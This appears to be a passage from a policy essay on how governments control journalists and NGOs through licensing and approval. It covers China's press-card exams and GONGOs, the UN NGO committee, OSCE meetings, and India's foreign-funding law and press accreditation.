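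Case histories can't show how much of the damage the law caused. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare countries that were equally repressive beforehand, some with such a law and some without. The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because they drew attention by going badly.

These cases are also imperfect tests of whether narrow rules widen. Russia's law was already broad in 2012. Georgia's 2024 law is a better test because its 20 percent threshold was exact. The government has not changed that threshold, but it passed a vaguer law within a year and put foreign grants under its own control. Even where precise wording stops officials from stretching a rule, a parliamentary majority can still pass another one.

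## What does approval do to those who receive it? Chinese press cards and government-organized NGOs

Russia and Georgia built registers for people and groups they distrusted. China also makes heavy demands on the journalists and NGOs it approves. A Chinese reporter with an official press card has met political conditions to get it, works for an employer that answers to the state, and can lose the card for breaching political discipline. If she drops a story for fear of losing the card, officials have kept the story from the public without refusing or punishing anyone. Approval may therefore give a government as much control as refusal does, and outsiders are much less likely to notice.

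### How a Chinese journalist gets a press card

China requires every journalist to hold a press card, according to *China Requires Journalists To Obtain New Press Cards To Practice Profession* (2009), an analysis by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. The card is therefore a licence, although officials describe it as accreditation. Officials have used the rule against people who report without a card. In 2007, police in Nanjing accused Sun Lin of doing so after he wrote about property disputes for Boxun News, a US-based website.

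At the end of 2022, China announced a national qualifying exam for journalists. The rules for 2026 appear in *关于北京地区2026年度新闻记者职业资格考试工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the Beijing city government's personnel bureau (北京市人力资源和社会保障局).

To sit the exam, an applicant must be on the staff of a news organization or have an employment contract with one, so freelancers cannot apply. She also needs a college diploma. Her employer then has to agree in writing that she may take the exam, and the city's press bureau checks the letter. An editor who finds a reporter troublesome can stop her at this point without an official having to reject her.

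Applicants must also support the leadership of the Communist Party, study the thought of its leader, Xi Jinping, and keep to the correct "guidance of public opinion". China Media Project, a research group, traces that phrase to the aftermath of the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989. It means the Party must control the press and public opinion to keep the regime stable. The notice excludes anyone with a criminal record, as well as journalists still serving a Party penalty or a professional ban. It sets no time limit on criminal records, so a reporter who went to prison for her work could not return to the profession.

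The notice set the exam for 24 October 2026. The exam has two three-hour papers, one on basic knowledge of journalism and one on reporting and editing, and candidates must pass both within two consecutive years. Each paper costs 69 yuan, about $10, so the fee keeps few people out.

An earlier test was more openly about loyalty. In 2019, Zheng reported in *Journalists in Chinese state media to be tested on loyalty* that about 10,000 reporters and editors in Beijing would take a pilot version on a phone app devoted to Xi's ideas. According to JournalismPakistan, the test had five sections, including one on Xi's thought and one on Marxist journalism. Candidates needed 80 out of 120 points to pass and could retake it only once.

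RFA's *China's Shiny New Press Card Means Total State Control of Media* reports that the press regulator had issued more than 205,000 new cards by 30 October 2020. With so many cards issued, the test can't have excluded a large part of the profession, but everyone who wanted a card had to learn the Party's answers. In RFA's *China forces journalists to take exam to demonstrate loyalty, political correctness*, a veteran journalist said the old test required people to parrot patriotic slogans. A former newspaper reporter expected the new exam to reduce the number of journalists, making the rest easier to control.

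Once a candidate has passed, her employer applies for the card. Newspapers publish the names of staff who are about to get one. In October 2025 海峡都市报 (2025), a daily in Fujian province, listed eight applicants and gave two telephone numbers for complaints about them, one at the provincial press bureau and one at the paper. According to Yanin's *China to grant 'more' press passes*, a rule introduced in 2014 also requires journalists to sign a secrecy agreement with their employer, in which they promise not to share information they obtain through their work. A reporter whose editor kills a story about a polluting factory would therefore break the agreement if she gave her notes to another newspaper or posted them online.

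### Renewal, withdrawal and bribery

The regulator verifies the cards every year, and journalists have to replace them every five years under rules made in 2005. By 30 April 2022, 180,075 journalists at 3,676 news organizations had gone through that year's check, according to China Media Project. The regulator suspended 353 of the journalists and 24 of the organizations for suspected violations.

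Officials can withdraw a card for several reasons, including a breach of political discipline. In 2009 the regulator announced a blacklist for journalists who lost their cards for breaking laws or regulations. CECC notes that under the profession's official ethics code, revised that year, journalists were to "be loyal to the Party" and put positive propaganda first. An accurate report on a failed flood defence could therefore count as unethical.

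The regulator suspended only about one journalist in 500 in 2022. Officials may be using the power sparingly, or journalists may already avoid anything that would lead to losing the card. The suspension rate is consistent with both explanations.

The number of cardholders has probably fallen. Officials expected the 2009 card exchange to affect about 260,000 people, roughly 80,000 more than went through the 2022 check. The two figures may not cover quite the same group, and the decline of printed newspapers would explain some of the difference.

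The government justifies the cards as a way to fight corruption. In 2009 the head of the regulator said that "fake" journalists had been extorting money from businesses by threatening to publish damaging stories. Officials also say the card protects real reporters, and the 2009 version included an instruction to governments at all levels to assist anyone who held it. That could help a reporter whom guards at a county office would otherwise turn away.

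Extortion by people posing as reporters is a problem in China, but licensed reporters take bribes too. In 2002 Liu Chang, a reporter at China Youth Daily, found that 11 journalists had accepted cash and gold nuggets to keep quiet about a mine explosion that killed 37 workers. Four of them worked for Xinhua, the official news agency, and the mine's bosses had singled them out for special treatment. A press card can make this corruption worse, because officials and businesses take licensed reporters more seriously and will pay more for their silence.

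Liu's story also suggests that approval doesn't silence everyone. He worked for an official newspaper and exposed reporters at the official news agency. But his targets were mine owners and corrupt reporters, and the Party had its own reasons to be angry with both. His investigation also appeared ten years before Xi came to power.

No one knows how much the press card adds to China's other controls. Without it, reporters would still have editors who answer to the Party, and the police could still jail them. The card probably matters most in ordinary cases, where a prison sentence would be out of proportion but the threat of losing a career is enough to deter a reporter.

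The state also prepares journalists long before they apply for press cards. In October 2025, propaganda officials, universities and journalists met in Beijing to discuss training, which China Media Project describes as preparation for the Party's "news and public opinion work". Officials also keep pursuing people who publish news without approval. *China tightens online news* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the capital's internet regulator announced a campaign against unlicensed interviewing, editing and publishing online.

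### Foreign correspondents and foreign NGOs

Foreign reporters in China do not take the exam, but they still need official papers to work. Residents hold a press card for foreign journalists, and those on short trips need a J-2 visa. Under guidance from a local foreign-affairs office, published by China Daily (2018), they are to show the card or visa to the people they interview, as well as to officials and police. They do not need local permission in places open to foreigners, but elsewhere they need approval before they interview anyone or take photographs.

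Because press cards expire, the government can pressure a news organization without expelling anyone. In September 2020 the authorities delayed renewing the press cards of five journalists from at least four outlets, including CNN and The Wall Street Journal, according to Geum's *China Delays Press Card Renewals for US Media Reporters*. A correspondent whose card is about to expire has a good reason to postpone a story about Xinjiang, the north-western region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Table.Media's *Press* (2026) notes that the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China warned in April 2026 of growing pressure on foreign reporters.

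Since January 2017, Chinese law has required foreign NGOs to find an official sponsor, usually a ministry or a government-run NGO, which monitors their work. The groups must also keep to fields such as education, technology, sport and poverty relief, according to *NGOs and Authoritarianism* (Heiss 2018). During the debate on the law, party officials called foreign NGOs a threat to national security.

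The law did not drive out all foreign NGOs. By May 2018 more than 1,000 had permanent or temporary legal status, and ten of them worked on labour issues. Heiss attributes this to the benefits authoritarian governments get from NGOs, including money, services and technical advice. Even Greenpeace, which has an office in Beijing, has advised the Chinese government and helped to draft laws on renewable energy.

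Sponsorship lets the government keep these benefits and avoid most of the risk. A ministry that sponsors a labour group can expect blame if the group helps workers organize a strike, so it has good reason to object to such a plan beforehand. The group has an incentive to propose only projects its sponsor will like.

### What counts as a GONGO

Government-run NGOs, which can act as sponsors under the 2017 law, are a type of government-organized NGO (GONGO). The name is a contradiction, and scholars disagree about which groups it covers. *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu, 2019) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to who founded a group and too little to what it does now. It considers both a group's origin and the strength of its present ties to the government. Those ties may be financial, such as grants and contracts,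 or political, such as needing an official sponsor to register.

| | Founded by the government | Founded by others |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties now | Prototypical GONGO, such as the Chinese-African People's Friendship Association | Government-influenced NGO, such as China's Amity Foundation or CARE in Britain |
| Weak ties now | Spun-off GONGO, such as the March of Dimes in the United States | Grassroots NGO, such as Oxfam |

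A group can't change its origin, but it can move between the rows. The March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio run from Franklin Roosevelt's White House and later became independent. An independent group can also move closer to the state if it starts to rely on government contracts or lets officials choose its leaders.

Money is the most important source of power for both NGOs and GONGOs. A typical GONGO gets it from the state, whereas an NGO has to raise it from donors. A group can also gain influence from its expertise, its reputation and the range of places where it works. Closeness to the government tends to damage a GONGO's reputation in liberal democracies, but it does much less harm in authoritarian countries, where people expect any NGO to deal with officials.

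The functions of NGOs and GONGOs also overlap, according to Hasmath and colleagues. Both raise issues, supply expertise to policymakers, lend legitimacy to a cause and monitor whether the authorities keep an agreement. But NGOs usually put pressure on a government from outside, through lobbying and the press, while GONGOs do it privately from within. This difference matters most when they monitor the authorities. A GONGO that finds a factory polluting a river may know that its sponsoring ministry wants the factory to meet an export target, and it may soften its findings to help.

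A GONGO answers first to its government, so it can't provide an independent check on official evidence. If it invents a successful programme, a state agency may take the programme over. Ordinary NGOs also have an accountability problem, because nobody elected them and it is often unclear who checks their evidence.

Funding alone is a poor way to tell government-organized NGOs from independent ones. CARE's British branch received 46 percent of its income from governments in the year to June 2015, though few people would call it an arm of the state. Doctors Without Borders, by contrast, received 89 percent of its income from private donors. German political parties have foundations that work around the world and receive part of their funding from state subsidies. A government's ability to choose a group's leaders or punish it for an unwelcome report matters more for oversight.

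### Useful services and crowded-out rivals

GONGOs often do useful work. Officials set many of them up to provide a service that the state could not or would not provide itself. Hasmath and colleagues cite a study that found that Azam, a Malaysian group with close government ties, could still achieve environmental and development goals. The China Youth Development Foundation has used its links with the Communist Youth League to benefit its programmes.

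GONGOs may also be able to change policy where outsiders can't. An independent group may spend years trying to get a meeting that a GONGO's director can arrange with a phone call. Where public criticism leads to prison, officials may hear advice only in private. This is a reasonable argument for working inside the system to improve schools or clean up a river, but it is much weaker when the problem is abuse by the officials who appointed the director.

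Moisés Naím, then editor of Foreign Policy magazine, argued against GONGOs in *Democracy's Dangerous Impostors* (Washington Post, 2007). He thought some were harmless, but said that government-backed groups in the former Soviet Union were crowding out legitimate ones. In 2003 a Kyrgyz association of NGOs organized a national petition asking the president, who had ruled since 1991, to run again. In Myanmar, the wives of the ruling generals ran a women's federation that attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. Such groups let a government claim that citizens support it, and they confuse foreigners trying to find out what citizens think.

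GONGOs can also crowd out independent groups by taking funding. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had disbursed about 40 percent of its $800 million in China to GONGOs by the time it left in 2013. Independent groups might have used some of that money. But Chinese groups generally needed an official sponsor to register, so many independent ones would have struggled to accept a large foreign grant even if no GONGO had applied.

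Heiss describes a similar process in Russia, where the government created a Public Chamber in 2004 to distribute money to civic groups. As later laws made foreign funding more dangerous, the chamber became one of the few legitimate sources of funds for Russian NGOs. The foreign-agent law therefore burdened the groups on the register and made other NGOs more dependent on the state for money. In the Palestinian territories, a sports club in Ramallah became an office through which members could get medical help from the ruling authority. This benefited the members, but it also made the club part of the system that kept the authority in power.

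Hasmath and colleagues leave open whether GONGOs push out independent groups or add to them. The examples of harm mostly come from countries where independent NGOs would have struggled even without GONGOs. To separate the effect of GONGOs from that of repression, researchers would need to compare places with similar levels of repression but different numbers of GONGOs. Crowding out is easier to judge where groups compete for the same limited resource, such as speaking time at an international meeting.

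### The UN Committee on NGOs

An NGO with UN consultative status can submit statements to the Human Rights Council, speak at its sessions, hold events in the building and talk to diplomats in the corridors. For people who cannot safely criticise their government at home, this access may be the only chance to confront its representatives in public. A committee of 19 states recommends which groups should get the status, and the UN's Economic and Social Council makes the final decision.

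Any state on the committee can question an applicant, which automatically defers the application to a later session. Once the NGO answers, a state can ask another question. Some questions are reasonable, since the committee ought to know who funds an applicant and what it does. But a state that wants to keep a group out never has to prove that the group is unsuitable, or even propose a rejection, because it can keep requesting information, such as another copy of the budget. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years before the council overrode the committee and granted it status in 2022.

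China asks more questions than any other member. It asked 747 between 2020 and 2024, 18 percent of the total, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains activists to work with the UN. An equal share for each of the 19 members would be about 5 percent. The number of questions does not show how many groups China delayed, since one applicant can get several and other states ask them too. A member might also ask more questions because it is more diligent.

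But diligent vetting should have made it harder for government-run groups to get in. In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 groups with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. People with state or party posts helped run 46 of them, and ten received more than half their funding from the state.

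ICIJ's reporters checked leaders' biographies, financial statements and annual reports. They did not count a group as a GONGO just for registering with the government and accepting official supervision, since every Chinese NGO must do that. The 47 groups they did not count are therefore not necessarily independent. Of all 106 groups, 53 publicly pledged loyalty to the Party, and 12 let it intervene in decisions such as choosing leaders or accepting large donations.

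CECC's *UPR Stakeholders’ Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports* found something similar among groups that had sent reports to the UN for a review of China's human rights record. Of the 41 groups from mainland China, 27 had charters online, and 24 of those charters required loyalty to the Party. CECC is a US government body with political reasons to look for such clauses, but anyone who reads Chinese can check them.

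The number of Chinese groups with consultative status has almost doubled since 2018, when evidence of the detention camps in Xinjiang was attracting international attention. From 2021, provincial and city governments offered seminars and online tutorials on how to apply. Three Chinese NGOs appeared on the Human Rights Council's speakers' lists in 2018. In 2024 there were 33, which appeared about 300 times in total, and none of them criticised China.

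The most active was the China Society for Human Rights Studies, which has had consultative status since 1998. It calls itself the country's largest non-governmental human rights organization, and three of its top leaders hold Party posts. A representative told ICIJ that it was simply an academic institution. At China's review in 2024, according to *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics*, a report by the news agency AFP, supporters of the government had more than half of the speaking slots for NGOs, which left fewer for people with complaints.

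UN status cannot be the main reason for the silence of these 33 groups. In September 2013 Chinese officials seized the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she tried to fly to Geneva for training in UN advocacy. She fell seriously ill in detention and died the following March. Anyone in China who thought of criticising the government in Geneva would have known they risked detention, whether or not they were accredited. But if officials encourage only loyal groups to apply and deter others with the threat of prison, the UN will hear almost entirely from loyal ones.

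Some of the activists told ICIJ that people from Chinese groups had also watched or harassed them. In March 2024, 15 activists met the UN human rights chief in an office outside the UN grounds because several were afraid to go inside. Four people who said they represented the Guangdong Human Rights Association came to the door uninvited. ISHR later identified one of them as a speaker for the China Society for Human Rights Studies. She told ICIJ that she could not remember whether she had been there. ISHR complained to the UN, which raised the incident with the Chinese government but said the evidence did not fully meet the criteria for its annual report on reprisals.

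The committee has failed both by keeping critics waiting and by letting in groups that imitate independent NGOs. More vetting by the same states would probably make the delays worse and do little to keep out the imitators. China can delay a Uyghur group with questions, and it has no reason to expose a Chinese group that its own officials helped to apply. Other members may do the same for their allies. Even if the criteria were reasonable, the results would depend on which governments sat on the committee.

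The UN Human Rights Office, which is separate from the committee, told ICIJ that it could not separate "authentic" NGOs from the rest, and called the distinction unworkable and open to abuse. The concern about abuse is reasonable, though the answer sounds evasive given that journalists sorted 106 groups using largely public information. A place on an official list of authentic NGOs would be valuable, and China would certainly lobby over who was on it. Its diplomats have already asked the UN to refuse accreditation to Tibetans and Uyghurs whom they call secessionists.

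### The OSCE's open door

The OSCE, which has 57 member states, is much more open. It has no narrow definition of civil society and admits groups without discrimination, according to SWP (2025), a German research institute. An activist from Tajikistan can speak at its human rights conference in Warsaw without a committee's approval, and so can supporters of her government.

*Unmasking GONGOS as Agents of Illiberalism* (Peyrouse, 2024) examines what these supporters said at the annual Warsaw meetings in 2018, 2019 and from 2022 to 2024, and at shorter meetings in Vienna in 2024. It concentrates on Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which supplied many of the GONGOs. Kazakhstan began bringing such groups around 2008, when it wanted to chair the organization and needed to counter criticism of its human rights record.

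Many groups recited constitutional guarantees. Khoma, a Tajik organization, said that its country's constitution met international standards but did not mention the laws against insulting the president. The Azerbaijan Institute for Democracy and Human Rights defended the April 2018 snap election, which the main opposition parties had boycotted. Other groups answered complaints by pointing to failings in the West or attacking the people who complained.

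Peyrouse describes some government-organized NGOs as formerly independent groups that officials had taken over, and says others supported the official line because they could not otherwise have continued their work. An organization that runs a real women's shelter may give a speech in Warsaw praising its country's president so that it can keep the shelter open. This is perhaps the clearest example of control through approval, because the staff could lose the shelter and the government can use that to obtain the speech.

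At the other extreme, what Peyrouse calls "ghost" GONGOs seem to exist only for international meetings. They have no visible activities at home and often give no website when they register. A check for a real office and a record of work would catch many of them, but it would miss the women's shelter.

Peyrouse does not claim to know who governs or pays for each group. He identifies GONGOs largely by what they say and their role at the meetings. This risks circular reasoning, because a sincere supporter of the Tajik government would sound much like a paid one. He also chose countries where GONGOs were prominent, so his study can't show what share of all speakers they made up. ICIJ's method of identifying GONGOs is stronger because it relies on leaders' jobs and published accounts, but it would be hard to repeat in Tajikistan, where less of that information is available.

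Open admission to the OSCE's Warsaw meeting has still protected critics better than the UN committee has. GONGOs can use up time in Warsaw, but they cannot keep an independent group waiting 15 years for admission, so their governments have had to use other methods. In 2016, members of Avangard, a Tajik GONGO, harassed the families of people who had criticised Tajikistan at the meeting. Russia blocked the decisions needed to hold the meeting in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the country chairing the OSCE had to organize a replacement conference each time.

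Human Rights House Foundation's *Disinformation and civic space* urged OSCE member states to set up a working group on government-organized NGOs (GONGOs), as Peyrouse had recommended, and to avoid reducing access for real civil society. Naím had earlier proposed independent agencies that would rate NGOs by their backers, independence and record, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. He sat on the board of the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds. He called it a GONGO and defended its work, but suggested that readers should not have to rely on his word.

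Disclosure is probably the safer remedy where approval gives a group only the chance to speak. Organizers could ask every group to name its leaders, their government posts and its main sources of money, then publish the answers next to its statements. A delegate who heard praise for China's human rights record could then see that the director of the speaker's group worked for the Party. Nobody would have to decide which NGOs were authentic, and no government could use the answers to keep a critic out of the room. Disclosure would be less useful where a sham group could do harm with the access, as it might with a restricted AI model. It could also endanger small groups from repressive countries, whose donors and staff may have good reasons to stay anonymous, so organizers would need to let them give some answers in confidence.

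## Can renewals and paperwork silence groups without a ban? India

India has competitive elections, working courts and many NGOs that criticise officials openly. Its home ministry also decides which NGOs may accept money from abroad, and each approval expires after five years. An official can silence a critical NGO by declining to renew its approval, because a group that relied on foreign grants may then be unable to pay its staff. The official does not have to label critics foreign agents, as Russia does, or threaten them with prison, as Georgia does.

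### How the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act works

India's parliament passed the first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 1976, out of concern that foreign countries were funding Indian politicians, columnists and newspapers. It considered banning foreign donations or only requiring recipients to report them, but settled on requiring permission. Registration under that act had no expiry date. The current act, passed in 2010, introduced the five-year limit, according to *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (Sriram, 2026), a brief for PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that analyses bills.

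To register, an NGO needs a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme and some record of work in its field. A group can instead ask for permission to accept a single donation. *Noel Harper and Others v. Union of India and Another* (2022), a Supreme Court of India judgment, sets out the other conditions. One director's conviction or pending prosecution, for any offence, is enough to block an application. The ministry must also believe that the donation is unlikely to harm, among other things, "the public interest" or harmony between communities. It must record its reasons for a refusal, but it can withhold them from the applicant if freedom-of-information law allows.

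Amendments in September 2020 tightened control over foreign donations. Every registered group must now receive them through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, though it can then move the money to an account elsewhere. It may spend no more than 20 percent on administration, down from 50 percent, unless the ministry approves more. It also may not pass any of the money to another organization. Before the amendments, a large charity could share a foreign grant with other registered groups and, with official approval, give part of it to unregistered ones, such as a village women's group with no accountant.

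The ministry can suspend a registration for up to 180 days while it investigates, and since 2020 it can extend the suspension by up to another 180 days. It can cancel a registration if the group made a false statement, broke the act or its conditions, or did no reasonable work in its field for two years, or if the ministry thinks cancellation is in the public interest. It must give the group a hearing before cancelling, and the group can appeal to a High Court.

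If the ministry refuses to renew a group's registration, the act gives the group neither of these protections. The group can still bring a constitutional petition, but that is slower and more expensive than a statutory appeal. An official who wants to end a registration therefore has a reason to wait for it to expire.

### Noel Harper and the 2020 amendments

The trustees who challenged the amendments ran charities for street children and migrant workers, among others. They argued that the ban on sharing grants would cut off small groups that depended on larger ones. In April 2022 three Supreme Court judges upheld almost all the amendments.

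The judges reasoned that nobody has a fundamental right to receive foreign donations, and that since Parliament could ban them altogether, it could also attach strict conditions. They thought foreign money could influence a country's politics, and pointed out that charities were still free to raise funds from Indians.

The judges also accepted the government's practical reasons. Some groups had passed grants along a chain of organizations, which made the money hard to trace. Each could spend up to half of what it received on administration, so two groups taking their full allowance would leave only a quarter of the original grant. The judges read the ban on such transfers fairly narrowly, so a charity may still pay a contractor to do part of its own project. They also accepted the government's reason for the Delhi branch rule, which was that officials had struggled to monitor accounts scattered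 across many banks. They softened one requirement, that office-holders supply numbers from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity scheme, by letting Indian citizens show a passport instead.

The Court's reasoning is weakest on transfers between two registered groups. Both groups would have had to report to the same ministry, so the petitioners asked what banning all such transfers added. The judges answered mainly that parliament had intended a strict regime. That doesn't explain why a lower cap on administrative costs and better reporting would have failed. ICNL's *Freedom of Association and India's FCRA* (2022) also criticised the Court for not interpreting the constitutional right to form associations.

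The judgment concerned the text of the amendments and did not decide whether the ministry had treated any particular critic unfairly. The judges said the possibility of abuse was no ground for striking down a law of this kind. Indian courts have sometimes narrowed the funding rules. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that a ban on foreign money for organizations with "political interests" covered only those involved in active or party politics, which protected groups that only campaign on public issues.

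### The 2026 rules and the bill on assets

In June 2026 the government amended the rules under the act for the tenth time since 2011. *New FCRA Rules and the debate over foreign funding* (Sharma, 2026) reports that NGOs must now choose their purposes from an official list, name the states where they will work and disclose their social media accounts. Groups with foreigners in senior posts will ordinarily not qualify, unless the foreigners are of Indian origin. A group seeking renewal must also have spent at least 1 million rupees (roughly $11,000) of foreign money over the previous two financial years.

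The government presents the spending rule as a way to remove dormant groups. In December 2025 the Indian press reported official notices to "inactive" NGOs, and lawyers writing for Conventus Law suggested that the ministry should first warn groups with unspent foreign funds and give them time to act. But small, active groups can also fall below the new minimum. Sriram gives the example of a rural library that costs 400,000 rupees a year to run. If it raises only what it needs, it will spend 800,000 rupees in two years and fall short.

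The library could soon lose its building if its registration isn't renewed. Under existing law, when a group's registration is cancelled or surrendered, an official authority takes over its foreign money and anything bought with it. A bill introduced in March 2026 would extend this to registrations that expire, including those the ministry refuses to renew. A charity that built a hospital with foreign donations years ago and now runs it on Indian money would have to keep renewing its registration, and keep spending foreign money, or lose the hospital. The authority would return the hospital if the charity regained its registration within a set time. Otherwise, the authority could sell it or hand it to a government department.

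The government says the bill would prevent misuse of foreign funds and still allow legitimate donations for purposes such as health care and disaster relief (Mehta 2026, *FCRA Bill 2026 seeks balance between security and foreign funding*). The government can also cite FATF's Recommendation 8 on terrorist financing, though a rule that covers every registered group is hard to reconcile with the revised version. The bill is milder than the current act in one respect, since it would cut the maximum prison sentence from five years to one.

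After protests from the opposition, both houses sent the bill to a joint committee on 12 August (The New Indian Express, *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses*, 2026). The committee had not reported by 6 December (The New Indian Express, *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report*). The government was likely to take up the bill in a session expected to open on 21 December, according to Nagaland Post's *FCRA Bill likely in Winter session* (2026).

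### Counting cancellations and lapses

In mid-2026 the ministry's website showed 14,449 active registrations, 22,498 cancelled ones and 15,212 that it deemed expired. Nearly three-quarters of these registrations were no longer in force. That share doesn't measure how many groups the government silenced, because some had closed and others no longer wanted foreign money. More than 19,000 of the cancellations date from 2011 to 2019, before the 2020 amendments.

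The expired registrations are the hardest to interpret, because the total combines groups that forgot the deadline with groups that expected a refusal and didn't apply. Outright refusals seem to be much rarer. The home ministry told parliament in 2022 that it had refused 466 renewals since 2020, according to Madhyamam's *FCRA renewal of 466 NGOs rejected since 2020*.

Ministers' answers to parliament suggest that the government mostly cancels registrations in large batches. One answer, reported by the news site Scroll, gave 6,677 cancellations from 2017 to 2021, while another, in Lokmat Times, gave only 1,827 from 2018 to 2022. If both count the same thing, at least 4,850 registrations must have been cancelled in 2017 alone. Most of the 1,827 were apparently cancelled in a second batch, because a minister said in December 2019 that the ministry had "recently" cancelled 1,808 (Rajya Sabha's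 *Proposal to amend FCRA rules* (2019)). That leaves only about 20 other cancellations from 2018 to 2022.

Officials are very unlikely to have studied the politics of 1,808 organizations one by one, so a mechanical reason such as missing accounts is plausible for the batches. The 20 or so others were more likely individual decisions, and a political motive would be easier to find in those cases.

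### Amnesty, Oxfam and the Centre for Policy Research

Three well-known organizations lost their foreign funding, or the use of it, by different administrative routes.

Amnesty International India had no registration to renew. In September 2020 it learned that the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, had frozen its bank accounts. It stopped work on 29 September and laid off its staff. Amnesty called the freeze a reprisal for its reports on Kashmir and on police conduct during that year's riots in Delhi. The home ministry replied that Amnesty had received permission to take foreign donations only once, in 2000, and that governments of different parties had refused it since. The ministry accused Amnesty's British arm of evading the refusals by sending money to Indian entities as commercial investment. That December the Karnataka High Court let the group withdraw 6 million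 rupees for salaries and other bills, which was not enough to reopen. In 2022 the directorate fined Amnesty India more than 500 million rupees.

Oxfam India lost its registration at the end of 2021, when the ministry refused to renew it. The charity worked in 16 states and said the decision would badly damage its relief work. In April 2023, the ministry set out its accusations when it asked the Central Bureau of Investigation to examine the group, saying Oxfam India had continued to pass foreign money to other organizations after the 2020 ban. Oxfam India said it had complied with the law. The act provides no appeal against a refused renewal, so the charity had no ordinary way to have a judge review the ministry's reasons.

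The Centre for Policy Research, one of India's leading think tanks, got about three-quarters of its budget from abroad. Tax officials inspected its offices in September 2022. The ministry suspended its registration in February 2023, extended the suspension, and cancelled the registration in January 2024. The centre went to the Delhi High Court during the suspension but did not get its registration back before the cancellation, and most of its staff left. Among its reasons, the ministry said the centre had used foreign money for current affairs programmes, which the act forbids. The centre said officials were treating policy reports on its website as current affairs programming. On that reading, almost any think tank that uses a foreign grant to publish research on government policy could lose its registration.

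The government had a legal argument in each case, and Amnesty's funding arrangements were unusual enough to justify an inquiry. But Amnesty closed and the Centre for Policy Research shrank to a fraction of its size before any court made a final decision on whether the government was right.

### Missed filings or selective enforcement?

The government says most groups lost their registration because they did not file annual returns, and there is good evidence for this. In 2014 the ministry told parliament that it had sent notices to 21,493 associations that had failed to file, according to the Lok Sabha's *Filing of Audit Report by NGOs* (2014). Scroll reported that Kiren Rijiju, the minister who gave that answer, later told parliament that unfiled returns had also led to more than 4,800 cancellations over three years.

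The ministry's list of cancelled groups at that time also included Greenpeace India, which had campaigned against coal mining, and Sabrang Trust, whose co-founder Teesta Setalvad had pursued officials in court over the 2002 riots in Gujarat. Thousands of obscure charities were on the list too, so it doesn't prove that officials singled these two out. But when more than 20,000 groups have broken the same rule, the ministry can lawfully punish almost any of them, and critics suspect that it excuses violations by groups it favours.

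When the government defended the 2020 amendments, it cited the 19,000 cancellations alongside groups' misuse of money, and the Supreme Court treated the cancellations as evidence of abuse. If most of those groups had only failed to submit their accounts, the figure is weak evidence of how they spent the money.

To test whether the ministry enforces its deadlines selectively, researchers would need a list of every group that filed late in a given year, the kind of work each did, and how the ministry responded. If groups that investigate officials lost their registration about as often as schools and clinics that were equally late, the official account would look right. Selective enforcement would be hard to deny if the ministry cancelled the registrations of those groups but only sent reminders to the clinics. Researchers would also want to know how long each renewal took, which groups with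 expired registrations had applied to renew, and the reason for each refusal.

The ministry presumably has most of this information but has been reluctant to release it. In March 2023, the day after a minister told parliament of 1,827 cancellations, Venkatesh Nayak of the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, an NGO, requested the cancellation orders. The ministry dodged the request, according to Scroll's *Home ministry dodges query on cancelling foreign contribution licences of non-profits* (2023). John Brittas, an opposition member of parliament, said in April 2026 that the upper house had disallowed his questions about cancellations and non-renewals since 2024. The Wire's *Why FCRA Draws Flak* reports that the government cited secrecy, even for aggregate figures. Some details of individual cases may be sensitive, but the number of refused renewals seems unlikely to be.

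### Press accreditation since 2022

Indian journalists do not need a licence. Those in the capital can apply to the Press Information Bureau, the central government's media office, for accreditation that gives them access to official sources and press material. *The Central Media Accreditation Guidelines, 2022* (Press Information Bureau, 2022) give the decision to a committee chaired by the bureau's head, with up to 25 members whom the government nominates. The police then check each successful applicant, and the home ministry must agree before the bureau issues a card, which lasts one calendar year.

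To get an accreditation card, an employed reporter needs five years' full-time experience. A freelancer needs 15 years and must already have held a card for at least five of them, so a journalist who has always worked freelance can't qualify. A news website gets no cards unless it has at least a million visitors a month, while a newspaper that sells more than 100,000 copies can have 15 cards. Limited space might justify quotas, but these quotas favour large employers over small investigative sites.

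The guidelines list ten grounds for suspending or withdrawing a card. Most are administrative, such as false documents or a change of employer. One is being charged, even without a conviction, with a serious offence for which police can arrest without a warrant. Another is acting in a way that is "prejudicial to the sovereignty and integrity of India", public order, decency or friendly relations with foreign states, or that involves defamation or contempt of court. This wording closely follows the constitution's list of permissible limits on free speech. But the constitution allows parliament to make laws on those grounds, which courts then apply. Under the guidelines, government nominees judge what is defamatory, as The Wire objected in 2022. The Wire also noted that the previous guidelines had no such clauses. The current guidelines do not provide for a hearing or an appeal.

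Later changes have been modest. The committee began requiring veteran journalists to prove each year that they were still working, for example with ten bylined articles, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Frequently asked questions on Media Accreditation Process*. In February 2025 the government revised the membership of the committee it had reconstituted a month earlier, according to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Re-Constitution of Central Media Accreditation Committee (CMAC)* (2025). Besides the official in the chair, the revised committee had 24 nominees. Three represented journalists' associations, and most of the other 21 came from established newspapers and broadcasters. Two of the 24 were freelancers.

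The Hindustan Times reported on 7 December 2026 that the Supreme Court had asked the government to respond to a petition for uniform rules on accrediting journalists (*SC issues notice to Centre on PIL seeking uniform journalist accreditation framework*). The government is to consider whether India needs a framework that distinguishes independent content creators from ordinary social media users. Uniform rules could give reporters the hearing and appeal that the 2022 guidelines omit. They could also bring YouTube journalists, who now publish without asking permission, into a system where the government chooses the accreditation committee.

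## Can courts and elections undo such controls? Hungary

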